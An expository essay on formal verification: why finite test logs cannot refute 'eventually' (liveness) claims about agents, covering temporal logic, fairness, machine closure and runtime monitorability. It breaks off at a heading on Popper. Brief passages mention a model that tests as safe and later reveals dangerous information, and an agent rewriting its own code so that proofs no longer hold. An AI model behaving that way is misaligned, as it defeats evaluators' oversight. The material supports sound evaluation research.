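# Why claims that an agent will eventually take every action cannot be refuted by finite tests

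## Runs, properties and the claim that an agent takes every action

To claim that an agent will eventually take every action is to claim that each action will happen at some time, with no deadline. People make such claims about systems that keep running, such as operating systems, learning programs and, more recently, AI agents, but a test of such a system stops after some number of steps. Computer scientists have worked on this mismatch since the late 1970s, and most of the vocabulary comes from them, including the division of requirements into safety (something bad never happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens).

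Suppose an agent manages the files on a computer. At each step it reads a file, writes to a file, asks its user a question, or deletes a file. A tester runs it for 10,000 steps and logs every action. The log contains thousands of reads and writes and a few hundred questions, but no deletions. A colleague claims that the agent will eventually take every action. The log cannot refute her claim, because the agent might still delete a file at a later step.

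The agent had many chances to delete something in ten thousand steps, which seems to count against her claim, but she never said when the deletion would happen. To decide whether the log refutes her claim, we first need to know what the log records and exactly what she is claiming.

### Runs, finite runs and policies

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat the execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, where each state after the first results from a single indivisible action. For an agent it helps to write down the action too. A *run* is then an infinite sequence of steps, each recording the agent's situation s and the action a that it takes:

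(s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), (s₃, a₃), …

In the example, s covers the files on the disk and whatever the user has typed, and a is one of read, write, ask and delete. A *finite run* is the part of a run that a test has observed, from the first step to the last one recorded. The tester's log is a finite run of 10,000 steps, and infinitely many runs begin with it. The agent deletes a file at step 10,001 in some of these runs, at step four million in others, and never in the rest.

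Treating runs as infinite may look suspicious, since somebody will eventually switch the agent off. In *Liveness*, part of an online tutorial on his specification language TLA+, Lamport grants that nothing runs forever. He compares infinite runs to the set of integers, which is a convenient abstraction even though nobody could write all of it down. Infinite runs are convenient here because nobody has to decide beforehand how long the system will stay on.

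Alpern and Schneider represent a program that halts by repeating its final state forever. When the run also records actions, the natural equivalent is to add endless empty steps in which the agent does nothing, because repeating the last real step would turn one final deletion into infinitely many. So if the agent shut down for good after step 10,000, its run is still fully defined and contains no deletion. But a reader can't tell from the log alone whether the agent had finished or the tester had stopped recording, or how much time had passed. Lamport warns against assuming that time advances with each step, and 10,000 steps could take an afternoon or a month.

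A *property* is the set of runs that meet some requirement. For example, "contains a deletion" is the set of all runs with at least one delete. Treating requirements as sets makes them easy to combine. The runs that contain every action are those that lie in all four sets, one for each action. Every run that begins with the tester's log already lies in the sets for read, write and ask, whatever comes later. For this run, the only part of the colleague's claim still open is that there will be a deletion.

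A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what has happened so far, and it may involve chance. One policy might forever pick at random among read, write and ask. Another might pick in exactly the same way for 10,000 steps and then delete the largest file. The two are equally likely to produce the tester's log.

Policies in machine learning often give every action some chance of being chosen at every step. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, study an agent that picks uniformly among all its actions with probability ε and otherwise favors actions with high estimated values. If the agent has four actions, each has a probability of at least ε/4 at every step, even as the policy changes with the estimates.

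The policy and the environment together determine which runs are possible and, where chance is involved, how probable they are. For example, if the file-handling agent deletes files only when the disk is full, then whether it deletes anything depends on how fast the user fills the disk.

### Always, eventually and infinitely often

Requirements on runs have to refer to time. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, argued that the prevailing notions of program correctness reduce to two, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that something holds throughout an execution. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows. Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, uses two operators, □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". If p is a statement about a single step, they work as follows.

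- □p ("always p") is true of a run if p is true at every step. An agent that never deletes anything has a run of which □(not delete) is true.
- ◇p ("eventually p") is true of a run if p is true at one step or more. A single deletion at step 12,000 makes ◇delete true.
- □◇p ("infinitely often p") is true of a run if, from every step onward, there is still a p to come. If the agent goes on reading files for ever, with pauses of whatever length, □◇read is true.

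The run whose only deletion is at step 12,000 shows why "infinitely often" needs its own expression. It satisfies ◇delete but fails □◇delete, because no deletion occurs after step 12,000.

Each of the basic operators can do the work of the other. Something is not always true exactly when it is eventually false, or, in the example from Lamport's later note on *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'*, if it doesn't always rain then it eventually stops raining. It follows that "never deletes" and "eventually deletes" are exact opposites on a single run. Every run satisfies one of them and no run satisfies both. The colleague's claim is the conjunction

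◇read and ◇write and ◇ask and ◇delete.

### One run, all runs, or probability one

That formula is true or false of a run, but the colleague was talking about an agent, which has many possible runs, so she could mean at least three things.

She may mean the run that the tester has started. The log contains its first 10,000 steps, and her claim is true if the rest of the run includes a deletion. Lamport calls this view linear time, in which only one future will actually occur at each moment and "eventually" refers to that future.

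Or she may mean every run that the agent could produce. Alpern and Schneider use this standard, under which a property holds for a program only if all of the program's runs lie inside the set. She is then wrong if even one possible run contains no deletion, whether or not that run ever takes place.

Lamport uses the name "branching time" for the corresponding view, in which all possible futures count as equally real. The title of his 1980 paper refers to how "sometime" and "not never" differ in this view. On a single run, they mean the same thing. Over many possible futures, "not never" requires a deletion in at least one future, while "sometime" requires a deletion in every future. Suppose that the agent tosses a coin once, at the start, and deletes a file at step 20,000 if it lands heads but never deletes anything if it lands tails. This agent could delete a file, but it is not bound to.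 People easily confuse "could" with "will" when they discuss what an agent does.

Finally, she may mean that the agent will take every action with probability one. A different agent might toss a fair coin before each step and delete a file whenever it lands heads. The chance of no deletion in the first n steps is (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows, so a deletion eventually happens with probability one. But an endless run of tails is still possible, since any given toss can land tails. Katoen (2011), in *PCTL Expressiveness*, a lecture on logics for probabilistic systems, uses a similar system to distinguish what eventually happens on all runs from what eventually happens with probability one. The first implies the second, but the converse fails.

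McIver and Morgan observe that if someone keeps flipping a coin whose bias is strictly between 0 and 1, it will almost certainly show heads at some point and tails at some point. This is the colleague's claim for an agent with two actions, and it holds even if nobody knows the bias.

In a system with finitely many states, knowing which moves are possible is enough to determine which events have probability one. With infinitely many states, it may not be. Katoen's example is, in effect, a walker on the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, who steps away from 0 with probability p and toward it otherwise. The walker reaches 0 with probability one if p is at most 1/2, but not if p is larger, even though the possible moves are the same in both cases. An agent whose memory of its past keeps growing may well have infinitely many states.

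The claim about all runs implies the claim about probability and the claim about the run in progress, but neither of them implies it. The claim about probability also does not imply the claim about the run in progress, because the runs without a deletion may together have probability zero and the run in progress could still be one of them. People reasonably ignore this gap in practice, but it matters when somebody asks whether a log could *prove* the claim false.

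### Who makes such claims

Designers of concurrent programs make such claims about schedulers. A scheduler picks which of several processes takes the next step, so "every action" becomes "every process gets its turn". Pnueli requires that the scheduler not delay any processor indefinitely while it is able to run. Assumptions like this are called *fairness* assumptions, and *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) surveys a dozen or more versions. In one example, two threads run side by side. One sets y to 0, and the other keeps adding 1 to y for as long as y is positive. y reaches 0 only if the scheduler at some point runs the first thread, and nobody can prove that it will without assuming some form of fairness.

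For finite systems, this is much the same as the claim about probability. A run is fair if, whenever it visits a state infinitely often, it also visits each possible next state infinitely often. Katoen shows that an event has probability one exactly when it happens on every fair run.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner say of fairness assumptions that "by default they are unwarranted", though they allow exceptions, such as the assumption that an unreliable channel will not lose every message forever. In their example, Bob keeps phoning Alice, who each time may pick up or do something else. Under all the usual notions of fairness, Bob must eventually get through, but Alice may have broken up with him and will never answer. The same objection applies to the file-handling agent, because having "delete" on its list of actions is no reason to think it will ever choose that action.

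Learning theorists make a stronger claim, that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this is an assumption of the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning, a method by which an agent learns the value of each action in each situation. Theorists usually ensure it, with probability one, by having the agent explore at random, as in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026).

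Evaluators of AI systems seldom state a claim of this kind, but they assume one whenever they treat a long test as having shown everything that an agent does. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), a study of language-model agents with no task to perform, has a section on what the agents consistently did not do across all 18 runs. This is a fair description of those runs, but it applies to the agents in general only if 18 runs of that length are enough to show everything they ever do. The paper itself recommends longer observation.

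Other researchers have given reasons to distrust that addition. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, note that people call a released model more often, and on more varied inputs, than testers do, so a behavior too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the example of a model that produces safe responses throughout a small beta test and then reveals dangerous information at some point during billions of requests.

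A tester who concludes from the log that the file-handling agent does not delete files is assuming that any action the agent will ever take first occurs within 10,000 steps. Neither fair scheduling in Pnueli's sense nor the theorists' condition that the agent try everything infinitely often sets such a limit. Pnueli listed the question of whether a system will respond within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds as a further domain, and confined his own paper to invariance and eventuality.

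## Safety, liveness and the argument that no finite run refutes the claim

Pnueli reduced program correctness to invariance and eventuality in 1977. That same year, Lamport (1977) made a very similar distinction in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* and chose the names that people still use. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. For example, "the program never stops with a wrong answer" is a safety property, and "the program stops" is a liveness property.

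Both examples predate the terms "safety" and "liveness". Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls that in 1967 Robert Floyd showed how to prove such properties of single-process programs. Lamport was writing multiprocess algorithms, few of which were supposed to stop, so he needed something more general. He took the terms from Petri net theory, where they have different meanings.

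The terms "safety" and "liveness" here have nothing to do with harm. For example, "the agent eventually deletes the user's only backup" is a liveness property, even though the deletion would be harmful.

Lamport's 1977 definitions of safety and liveness were informal. He defined safety precisely in 1984, and the following year Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness and gave their own definition of safety.

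### The two definitions

Write σ for a run and σᵢ for its first i steps. Write α for any finite run, β for any infinite sequence of steps that might follow it, and αβ for the run that results from joining the two. A property P is a safety property if

∀σ ( σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β ( σᵢβ ∉ P ) ).

If a run breaks a safety property, it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens afterward can undo the violation. "Never deletes" is a safety property because any run that breaks it has a first deletion, say at step 12,000, and every other run with the same first 12,000 steps breaks it too.

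A property P is a liveness property if

∀α ∃β ( αβ ∈ P ).

A property is a liveness property if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider quote Cicero in a footnote: "While there's life there's hope." "Eventually deletes" and "deletes infinitely often" are both liveness properties, because any finite run can be followed by one deletion or by endless deletions.

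The colleague's claim combines four "eventually" statements. Any finite run α can be continued by a β that starts with read, write, ask, delete and then goes on in any way, so her claim is a liveness property. The combination has to be checked even though each of the four parts is a liveness property on its own, because a combination of liveness properties is not always a liveness property. For example, "from some point on, the agent only reads" and "from some point on, the agent only writes" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider report that Plotkin, who suggested the geometric view of safety and liveness described below, was unhappy with their definition for this reason.

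Some properties are neither safety nor liveness, such as "the first action is a read, and a deletion happens eventually". A log that opens with a write shows that the run violates this property. A run that opens with a read may still violate it by never deleting anything, but no finite part of the run can show this. The only property that is both safety and liveness is the set of all runs, which every run satisfies.

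The colleague's claim also meets a stricter definition that Alpern and Schneider considered, *absolute liveness*. A property has absolute liveness if some run satisfies it and every run that satisfies it still does so after any finite run is added to the front. The claim passes because a run that contains all four actions still contains them whatever comes before. "A deletion eventually follows every question" fails this test. A run of nothing but reads satisfies it, because it contains no questions, but no longer does once a single question is added to the front. Alpern and Schneider thought that such requirements should count as liveness, so they kept the wider definition.

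### The argument from continuation

The argument that the tester's log cannot refute her claim has three premises.

1. A test yields only a finite run.
2. Every finite run has a continuation in which the missing actions occur.
3. A finite run refutes a claim only if the claim is false on every continuation of that run.

So no finite test can refute the claim. Lamport's *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (2019) gives the same reasoning for a variable x that should eventually equal 3. Any finite run can still satisfy this requirement if it continues with a state in which x is 3, whatever states come after.

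The premise about continuations is the definition of liveness applied to the claim. Kupferman and Vardi (2015), in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, call a finite run a *bad prefix* of a property if none of its continuations satisfies the property. They call a property *counterable* (here, refutable) if it has at least one bad prefix. The refutable properties are therefore exactly those that are not liveness properties. The colleague's claim is easy to classify, but not every formula is. Kupferman and Vardi show that deciding whether a temporal-logic formula expresses a liveness property can take memory exponential in the formula's length.

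The argument holds for a log of any length. If the tester had recorded ten billion steps without a deletion, the same four actions could still follow. Running the agent many times doesn't help either. Ultes-Nitsche points out that even someone who observed all of a system's finite behaviors could not tell whether it satisfies a property fully or only "up to liveness".

Suppose one agent always reads for a finite number of steps, with no upper limit, then deletes one file and goes back to reading forever. A second agent can do the same, but it can also read forever without deleting anything. The two agents can produce exactly the same finite logs, yet "eventually deletes" is true of every run of the first agent and false of one run of the second.

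This argument concerns only logical refutation. Ten thousand steps without a deletion may still be a good reason to doubt that one will ever happen, depending on what else the tester knows.

### Every property has a safety part and a liveness part

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so we can split any claim about a run into a part that a finite run could refute and a part that it could not. Their proof uses a notion of distance between runs.

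In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (2000) defines the distance between two runs as 1/n if they first differ at step n, so runs that agree for longer are closer together. For example, two runs that agree for 10,000 steps and differ at the next step are 1/10,001 apart.

A set of runs is *closed* if it contains every run that its members come arbitrarily close to. A run of n reads, then one deletion, then reads forever gets arbitrarily close to the run of only reads as n grows. Each of these runs contains a deletion, but the run they approach does not, so "contains a deletion" is not closed. "Never deletes" is closed, because a run with a deletion at step k differs from every run without deletions at step k or earlier, and so is at least 1/k away from all of them.

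A set of runs is *dense* if it has members arbitrarily close to every run, just as there are fractions arbitrarily close to every real number. The set of runs that contain a deletion is dense, because we can get within any chosen distance of a given run by copying enough of its steps and then adding a deletion.

The safety properties are exactly the closed sets, and the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets. This is because a set has members arbitrarily close to a run σ exactly when every finite beginning of σ can be extended to a run in the set.

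For any property P, let C(P), the *closure* of P, be the set of runs whose finite beginnings can all be continued to a run in P. Let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside C(P). Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, use these two sets to prove the theorem in a few lines of algebra. In terms of runs, the proof goes as follows.

- C(P) is a safety property. If a run is outside C(P), some finite beginning of it has no continuation in P. Every run with the same beginning is outside C(P) for the same reason, so the violation shows up at a finite point and nothing later can repair it.
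- L is a liveness property. Take any finite run α. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If α has no continuation in P, then all its continuations are outside C(P), and L contains all of those.
- P is the intersection of C(P) and L. Every run in P is also in C(P), since the run itself continues each of its own beginnings. Every run in P is in L by construction, and the only other runs in L are outside C(P). That leaves exactly the runs in P.

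For the colleague's claim, every finite run has a continuation in P, so C(P) is the set of all runs, and a finite run cannot refute any part of her claim.

Suppose she now claims instead that the agent will eventually delete a file and will ask its user at least one question before the first deletion. A finite run refutes this claim if it contains a deletion with no question before it. Any other finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies the claim. C(P) is therefore the requirement that no deletion comes before the first question, which an agent that never deletes anything satisfies. L contains the runs in which a question precedes the first deletion and the runs in which a deletion occurs with no question before it. These are all the runs with a deletion, so L is the requirement that the agent eventually deletes a file.

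The log "read, write, delete" refutes the new claim because it violates the safety part. The tester's log of 10,000 steps cannot refute the claim, because it contains hundreds of questions and no deletions. Once the agent has asked a question, nothing later can violate the safety part. That leaves only "eventually deletes", which no finite run refutes.

Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, mention that other authors classed mixed requirements of the form "p until q" as liveness, but disagree because if p fails before q has happened, nothing later can repair the violation.

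Alpern and Schneider's paper of 1985 also contains a less well-known theorem, which sounds at first as if it contradicts the one above. Provided there are at least two possible states, every property is also the intersection of two *liveness* properties. Take "never deletes", which a single deletion refutes. It is the intersection of these two claims:

- The agent never deletes anything, or from some point on it only reads.
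- The agent never deletes anything, or from some point on it only writes.

No finite run refutes either claim, since the agent might still settle into endless reading or endless writing. But it can't do both, so if both claims are true, the agent never deletes anything. One deletion therefore refutes the two claims taken together, which someone who checks them separately will miss.

### When the agent cannot continue the run

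The definition of liveness allows any sequence of steps as a continuation. A real agent can produce only some of these sequences, and a tester who knows something about the agent may be able to rule out every continuation that contains a deletion. In that case, the premise that every finite run has a suitable continuation fails. This can happen in at least three ways.

The agent may have shut down for good, so that only empty steps can follow.

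Suppose that at step 6,000 the user revokes the agent's permission to delete files, and nothing can restore it. If the agent has not deleted a file by then, it never will, even if it goes on reading and writing for years.

The program may rule out deletion. It might choose among all four actions for the first hundred steps and then only among read, write and ask. If it has not deleted anything by the end of step 100, it never will.

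In all three cases, a tester can use the log to refute the claim only by also knowing that the shutdown is permanent, that nobody can restore the permission, or that the program works as described. The log alone doesn't establish any of these facts. A tester can sometimes refute the claim in a similar way when a deterministic agent returns to exactly the same configuration, but this also requires knowledge of the agent.

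Kupferman and Vardi describe a system that should eventually respond to every request but can enter an error state in which it stops sending responses. The requirement is not a safety property, and a finite run that enters the error state has logically possible continuations that satisfy it, but the system cannot produce any of them. They call such a run bad *relative to the system* and suggest that verification tools should report it to users, since it is more helpful than an infinite counterexample.

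They also define a probabilistic version, in which a finite run is bad if the continuations that satisfy the property have a total probability of zero. In their example, a system should eventually stop allocating memory, but it can reach a state in which it allocates memory after every request. It would still meet the requirement if requests stopped arriving, but that has probability zero.

For a large class of properties, including everything expressible in the temporal logic of the previous section, they prove that a random run has probability zero of violating the property without ever passing such a point. They report similar results for runs of a known system with finitely many states. For the file-handling agent, this means that if it has finitely many states, moves among them at random and never deletes a file, then with probability one it eventually enters a region from which it cannot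 reach a deletion. A tester who knew all the possible moves could see this happen. The colleague's claim is therefore much easier to refute with a complete map of a small system than with only a log.

### Liveness relative to a system

To handle such cases in general, let S be a safety property that describes which steps the system can take. A property L is a liveness property *relative to S* if every finite run that S allows has a continuation that satisfies both S and L. The pair (S, L) is then *machine closed*, which means that adding L to S rules out no finite run that S allows. If the pair is machine closed, the argument from continuation applies to the known system, and no finite run of the system refutes L. Otherwise, at least one finite run refutes it.

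Lamport gives an example in which machine closure fails. A variable x starts at 1, and each step that changes it multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. Let L require x to be odd infinitely often. On its own, L is a liveness property, because endless odd values can follow any finite sequence of values. But under the rules for x, one multiplication by an even number makes x even forever. L therefore in effect forbids multiplication by 2, 4 or 6, although it doesn't mention individual steps. In his 2000 paper, Lamport says that a system with a machine-closed specification can never "paint itself into a corner". In this example a single doubling does that, and any finite run that contains one refutes L.

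In *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a post on the TLA+ users' mailing list, somebody asks whether the decomposition theorem always produces a machine-closed pair, and sketches why it should: any finite run that C(P) allows has a continuation in P, and P is the intersection of C(P) and L. If we apply the theorem to Lamport's example as a whole, the safety part becomes "x starts at 1, and each change multiplies it by 3, 5 or 7". The safety part now rules out even numbers, so a test can detect a violation.

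Frank Dederichs and Rainer Weber, who introduced relative liveness in 1990, regarded it as an anomaly that a requirement about the infinite future could rule out finite behavior. They blamed Alpern and Schneider's definitions and wanted people to write only machine-closed specifications. Abadi, Alpern and colleagues argued in *Preserving Liveness* (1991) that "the problem lies in the nature of liveness, not in its definition". They agreed that most reasonable specifications will be machine closed but rejected a ban on the others. Some specifications are simpler without machine closure, such as a general database specification that Lamport had published, and others lose it during a proof that one specification implements another.

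I find their reply convincing for the present question too.

Whether a finite run could refute an "eventually" claim depends partly on what the system can do. Suppose S lets the agent permanently give up its own permission to delete at any step. Then "eventually deletes" is not a liveness property relative to S, because a log in which the agent gives up the permission before deleting anything has no continuation in S that includes a deletion.

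The colleague could respond by weakening her claim to "if deletion is possible infinitely often, the agent deletes infinitely often", a requirement computer scientists call *strong fairness*. An agent that has halted or permanently lost its permission to delete satisfies it trivially. Lamport's 2000 paper includes his earlier result with Abadi that if S consists of a starting condition and a list of permitted steps, then S and strong fairness for any of those steps form a machine-closed pair. Any finite run that obeys S can continue in a way that satisfies the weaker claim if the agent deletes a file whenever it can, takes another permitted step when it can't, and stands still when no step is possible. Even a tester who knows every permitted step therefore cannot refute the weaker claim with a finite run. Without the "if" clause, that tester could refute the claim with a finite run that leaves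 deletion permanently impossible.

### Reading the code instead

An obvious objection is that reading the agent's code can refute the colleague's claim without a log. If the code contains no way to delete a file, her claim is false. Lamport (2024) grants this in a footnote in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, where he writes that if we know a run satisfies the program, we can often tell from the program's description that x never equals 42, without looking at the run.

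The objection is correct, but it describes a proof about the program, not a test result. The proof would hold even if nobody had ever run the agent. It covers all infinite runs because it starts from the rule that generates them, whereas a test supplies only the beginning of one. Some cases combine a test with a proof, such as the program that drops deletion from its choices after step 100. Its log shows that no deletion happened in the first hundred steps, and its code shows that none can happen later.

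Such a proof depends on an accurate description of the program. The file-handling agent can write to files, perhaps including the one that holds its own code. If it can change that file, it may later run different code from what somebody read.

Lamport noted in 1977 that proofs about programs take different forms for safety and liveness. To prove a safety property, one looks for an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step keeps true. Suppose the agent's memory contains a switch that is off at first. Only asking a question turns it on, nothing turns it off, and the code permits deletions only while it is on. Then "if the agent has deleted a file, the switch is on" is an invariant, so no deletion comes before the first question, however long the agent runs.

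Proving a liveness property also requires a measure that keeps decreasing until the required event happens, but cannot decrease forever. Suppose the agent has a pile of unread files, reads one of them at each step, and deletes a file once the pile is empty. The number of unread files falls with every read and can't fall below zero, so the agent must eventually delete a file. If the pile starts with 500 files, the proof also gives a deadline for the deletion, but it doesn't depend on knowing the size of the pile.

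The claim that an agent will eventually take every action assumes that the agent keeps getting its turn. When Lamport proved safety properties, he could allow executions in which the same process takes every step, but he had to exclude them to prove liveness.

Alpern and Schneider (1986) explain why safety and liveness properties call for different kinds of proof. They represent a property by an automaton that reads a run step by step and accepts it if it passes through certain marked states infinitely often. The automaton for "never deletes" has a single marked state. It stays there unless it reads a deletion, in which case it has no available move and rejects the run. An invariant is enough to prove that the automaton never reads a deletion.

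The automaton for "eventually deletes" always has a move available. It stays in an unmarked state until the first deletion, then moves to a marked state and stays there. It rejects a run only if it stays in the unmarked state forever. To rule that out, a proof needs a measure that decreases while the automaton is in the unmarked state.

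## Different meanings of "takes every action" and what a finite run can decide about each

The argument from continuation applies to every liveness property, so no finite run can refute one. People who say that an agent will take every action may mean any of several liveness properties, but a finite run can prove only one of these true.

A finite run *confirms* a claim if the claim is true on every continuation of that run. Kupferman and Vardi call such a run a *good prefix*, the counterpart of a bad prefix.

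### Every action at least once

The colleague's own claim was "◇read and ◇write and ◇ask and ◇delete". Suppose the tester continues past 10,000 steps and the agent deletes a file at step 12,000. The log now contains all four actions, so her claim is true whatever the agent does next. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that no further observation can reverse a verdict of this kind. A tester who has only the log can confirm her claim or report that the question is still open, but can never refute it.

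A log can confirm her claim because the list of actions is finite. Suppose instead that the agent writes texts, and that each possible text counts as a separate action. The claim is then

◇(writes t) for every text t,

which amounts to infinitely many "eventually" statements. After any number of steps the agent has written only finitely many texts, so no finite run confirms the claim. No finite run refutes it either, because the agent could still write all the remaining texts, starting with the shortest.

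If the texts have a fixed length, the list is finite again. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰ texts of exactly 100 characters, or about 10¹⁴³. A log containing all of them would confirm the claim, but it would be too long for anyone to ever produce.

The claim may be that the agent takes every action *in every situation*. If a situation includes everything the user has typed so far, there are infinitely many situations, so no finite log can cover them all, even if the agent has only four actions.

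### Every action again and again

A stronger claim is that each action happens infinitely often:

□◇a for every action a.

The deletion at step 12,000 doesn't confirm that the agent deletes infinitely often, since it may never delete anything again. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, build this property from simpler ones. For each number i, a finite run can confirm that the agent deletes at least i times. The agent deletes infinitely often if all of these claims are true, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A tester who has logged 500 deletions has confirmed only the first 500 claims, which leaves infinitely many unconfirmed.

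Strong fairness, the colleague's fallback in the previous section, demands this only of actions that are available infinitely often. If av(a) means "action a is available at this step", its formula is

□◇av(a) ⇒ □◇a for every action a.

*Weak fairness* asks for less:

◇□av(a) ⇒ □◇a for every action a.

Weak fairness requires the agent to take an action infinitely often only if, from some point on, that action is available at every step. If every morning the user grants permission to delete, and every evening withdraws it, forever, an agent that never deletes anything violates strong fairness because the permission keeps coming back, but it doesn't violate weak fairness because the permission is never permanent. Every run that satisfies strong fairness also satisfies weak fairness.

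A finite run can neither refute nor confirm either requirement. Whatever has happened so far, all four actions might be available at every later step. The agent could then take them in rotation, which satisfies both requirements, or only read, which violates both. The exploration condition in learning theory has the same form as strong fairness, with "the agent is in situation s" in place of "a is available".

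These versions can't be ranked on a single scale of strength. An agent that takes each of the four actions infinitely often also takes each at least once and is strongly fair, but a strongly fair agent may never delete anything if it never has permission. If the tester knows that the agent permanently lost its permission before deleting anything, the tester can use the same log to refute "eventually deletes" and confirm strong fairness for deletion.

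### "Never deletes" and "could always delete"

One deletion refutes "never deletes" and confirms its negation, "eventually deletes". No finite run can confirm "never deletes" or refute "eventually deletes", so a log of 10,000 steps without a deletion doesn't prove whether the agent will ever delete something.

The negation of "deletes infinitely often" is "from some point on, never deletes again", or ◇□(not delete). No finite run can prove or refute this claim either, since the agent might delete a file at the next step or might already have deleted its last one.

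"Deleting always remains possible" means that from every point the agent could reach, at least one possible continuation contains a deletion. Suppose one agent picks at random among read, write, ask and delete at each step, and another picks at random among only read, write and ask. Both could by chance read forever and produce identical runs, even though deleting always remains possible for the first agent and is never possible for the second. Even a complete infinite run would therefore not settle the claim, because it is about all the runs that an agent could produce.

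For the same reason, "available" in the two fairness formulas must refer to something the log records, such as a permission. If it meant "the policy might choose this action", fairness would no longer be a property of runs.

### The versions in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy

Except for "never deletes" and "deleting always remains possible", all of these claims are liveness properties, so that label doesn't separate the confirmable one from the rest. A finer classification comes from Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*. It has six classes, four of which have simple typical formulas, where p is a statement about the run up to the current step:

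- *safety*: □p
- *guarantee*: ◇p
- *recurrence* (also called response): □◇p
- *persistence*: ◇□p

*Obligation* properties are combinations of safety and guarantee properties, and *reactivity* properties are combinations of recurrence and persistence properties.

Because p may refer to the past, we can often combine several requirements into one. The colleague's four "eventually" statements are equivalent to the single statement that eventually all four actions have occurred, so her claim is a guarantee property. Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, combines "infinitely often" statements similarly. The agent takes each of the four actions infinitely often if and only if it completes infinitely many rounds, where a round ends once the agent has taken all four actions since the previous round ended.

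The claim about texts is also a recurrence property, although its formula doesn't contain "infinitely often". We can list all the texts and, after each step, count how many come before the first one the agent hasn't yet written. The agent eventually writes every text if and only if this count rises infinitely often.

Weak fairness for an action means that, infinitely often, the agent takes the action or the action is unavailable. This has the form □◇p. Strong fairness means that either the action is never available from some point on, or the agent takes it infinitely often, so it combines a persistence condition with a recurrence condition.

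| Claim | Formula | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes | □(not delete) | yes | no | safety |
| Each of finitely many actions at least once | ◇a for each a | no | yes | guarantee |
| Each of infinitely many actions at least once | ◇a for each a | no | no | recurrence |
| Each action infinitely often | □◇a for each a | no | no | recurrence |
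| Weak fairness | ◇□av(a) ⇒ □◇a for each a | no | no | recurrence |
| From some point on, no more deletions | ◇□(not delete) | no | no | persistence |
| Strong fairness | □◇av(a) ⇒ □◇a for each a | no | no | reactivity |

Requirements like the colleague's are rare among the patterns that engineers use. The documentation of Spot, a software tool for temporal logic, classifies 55 formula patterns that Dwyer et al. published in 1998. It lists 37 as safety patterns and 12 as recurrence patterns, but only one as a guarantee pattern.

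Some authors, including van Glabbeek, use "liveness" to mean what Manna and Pnueli call "guarantee". In that usage, "deletes infinitely often" is not a liveness property.

### Whether a monitor can still hope for a verdict

A *monitor* is a program that watches a run and reports a verdict on a property as soon as it can. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) allows three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. A monitor can't always work out the verdict on a combined claim from the verdicts on its parts. For example, before the first step, "eventually deletes" and "never deletes" are both inconclusive, but "eventually deletes or never deletes" is already true.

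"Inconclusive" may mean that the monitor has no verdict yet or that it will never have one. Bauer and colleagues call a finite run *ugly* if no continuation of it can produce "true" or "false". For the colleague's original claim, the tester's log of 10,000 steps is not ugly, because a later deletion would produce the verdict "true". For "deletes infinitely often", every finite run is ugly, including the one with no steps.

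Bauer and colleagues call a property *monitorable* if it has no ugly finite runs, meaning runs that cannot be extended to one that yields a verdict. Pnueli and Zaks asked in 2006 whether a finite run can be extended this way, and later authors disagree about whether this must be possible for every finite run or only for some. Amjad and colleagues call the more lenient version *weak monitorability*. For example, "the first action is a write, or the agent deletes infinitely often" is weakly monitorable, because a run that opens with a write confirms it, though any other opening is ugly.

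All safety, guarantee and obligation properties are monitorable in Bauer and colleagues' sense, including "never deletes" and "each of finitely many actions at least once". The other five claims in the table are not even weakly monitorable, and neither is "every request is eventually granted", a common requirement for software that serves users. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) uses this requirement to show why an algorithm that detects futile monitoring in advance is useful.

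A property can be monitorable and still never receive a verdict. If the agent reads forever, the monitor for the colleague's claim reports "inconclusive" forever, even if the agent has already written and asked, so that a single deletion would produce the verdict "true". *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) criticizes definitions of this type because they keep a verdict possible without guaranteeing one. One property it discusses passes the usual test, yet infinitely many runs that satisfy it, and infinitely many that violate it, never receive a verdict.

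Amjad and colleagues therefore also define *strong monitorability*, which requires a verdict on every run after finitely many steps. They prove that a property is strongly monitorable exactly when it is both a safety property and a guarantee property. "Deletes within the first 10,000 steps" is strongly monitorable, but "deletes at some point" is not. Even then, the monitor must be able to assume that the run will continue.

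### Popper on statements of existence

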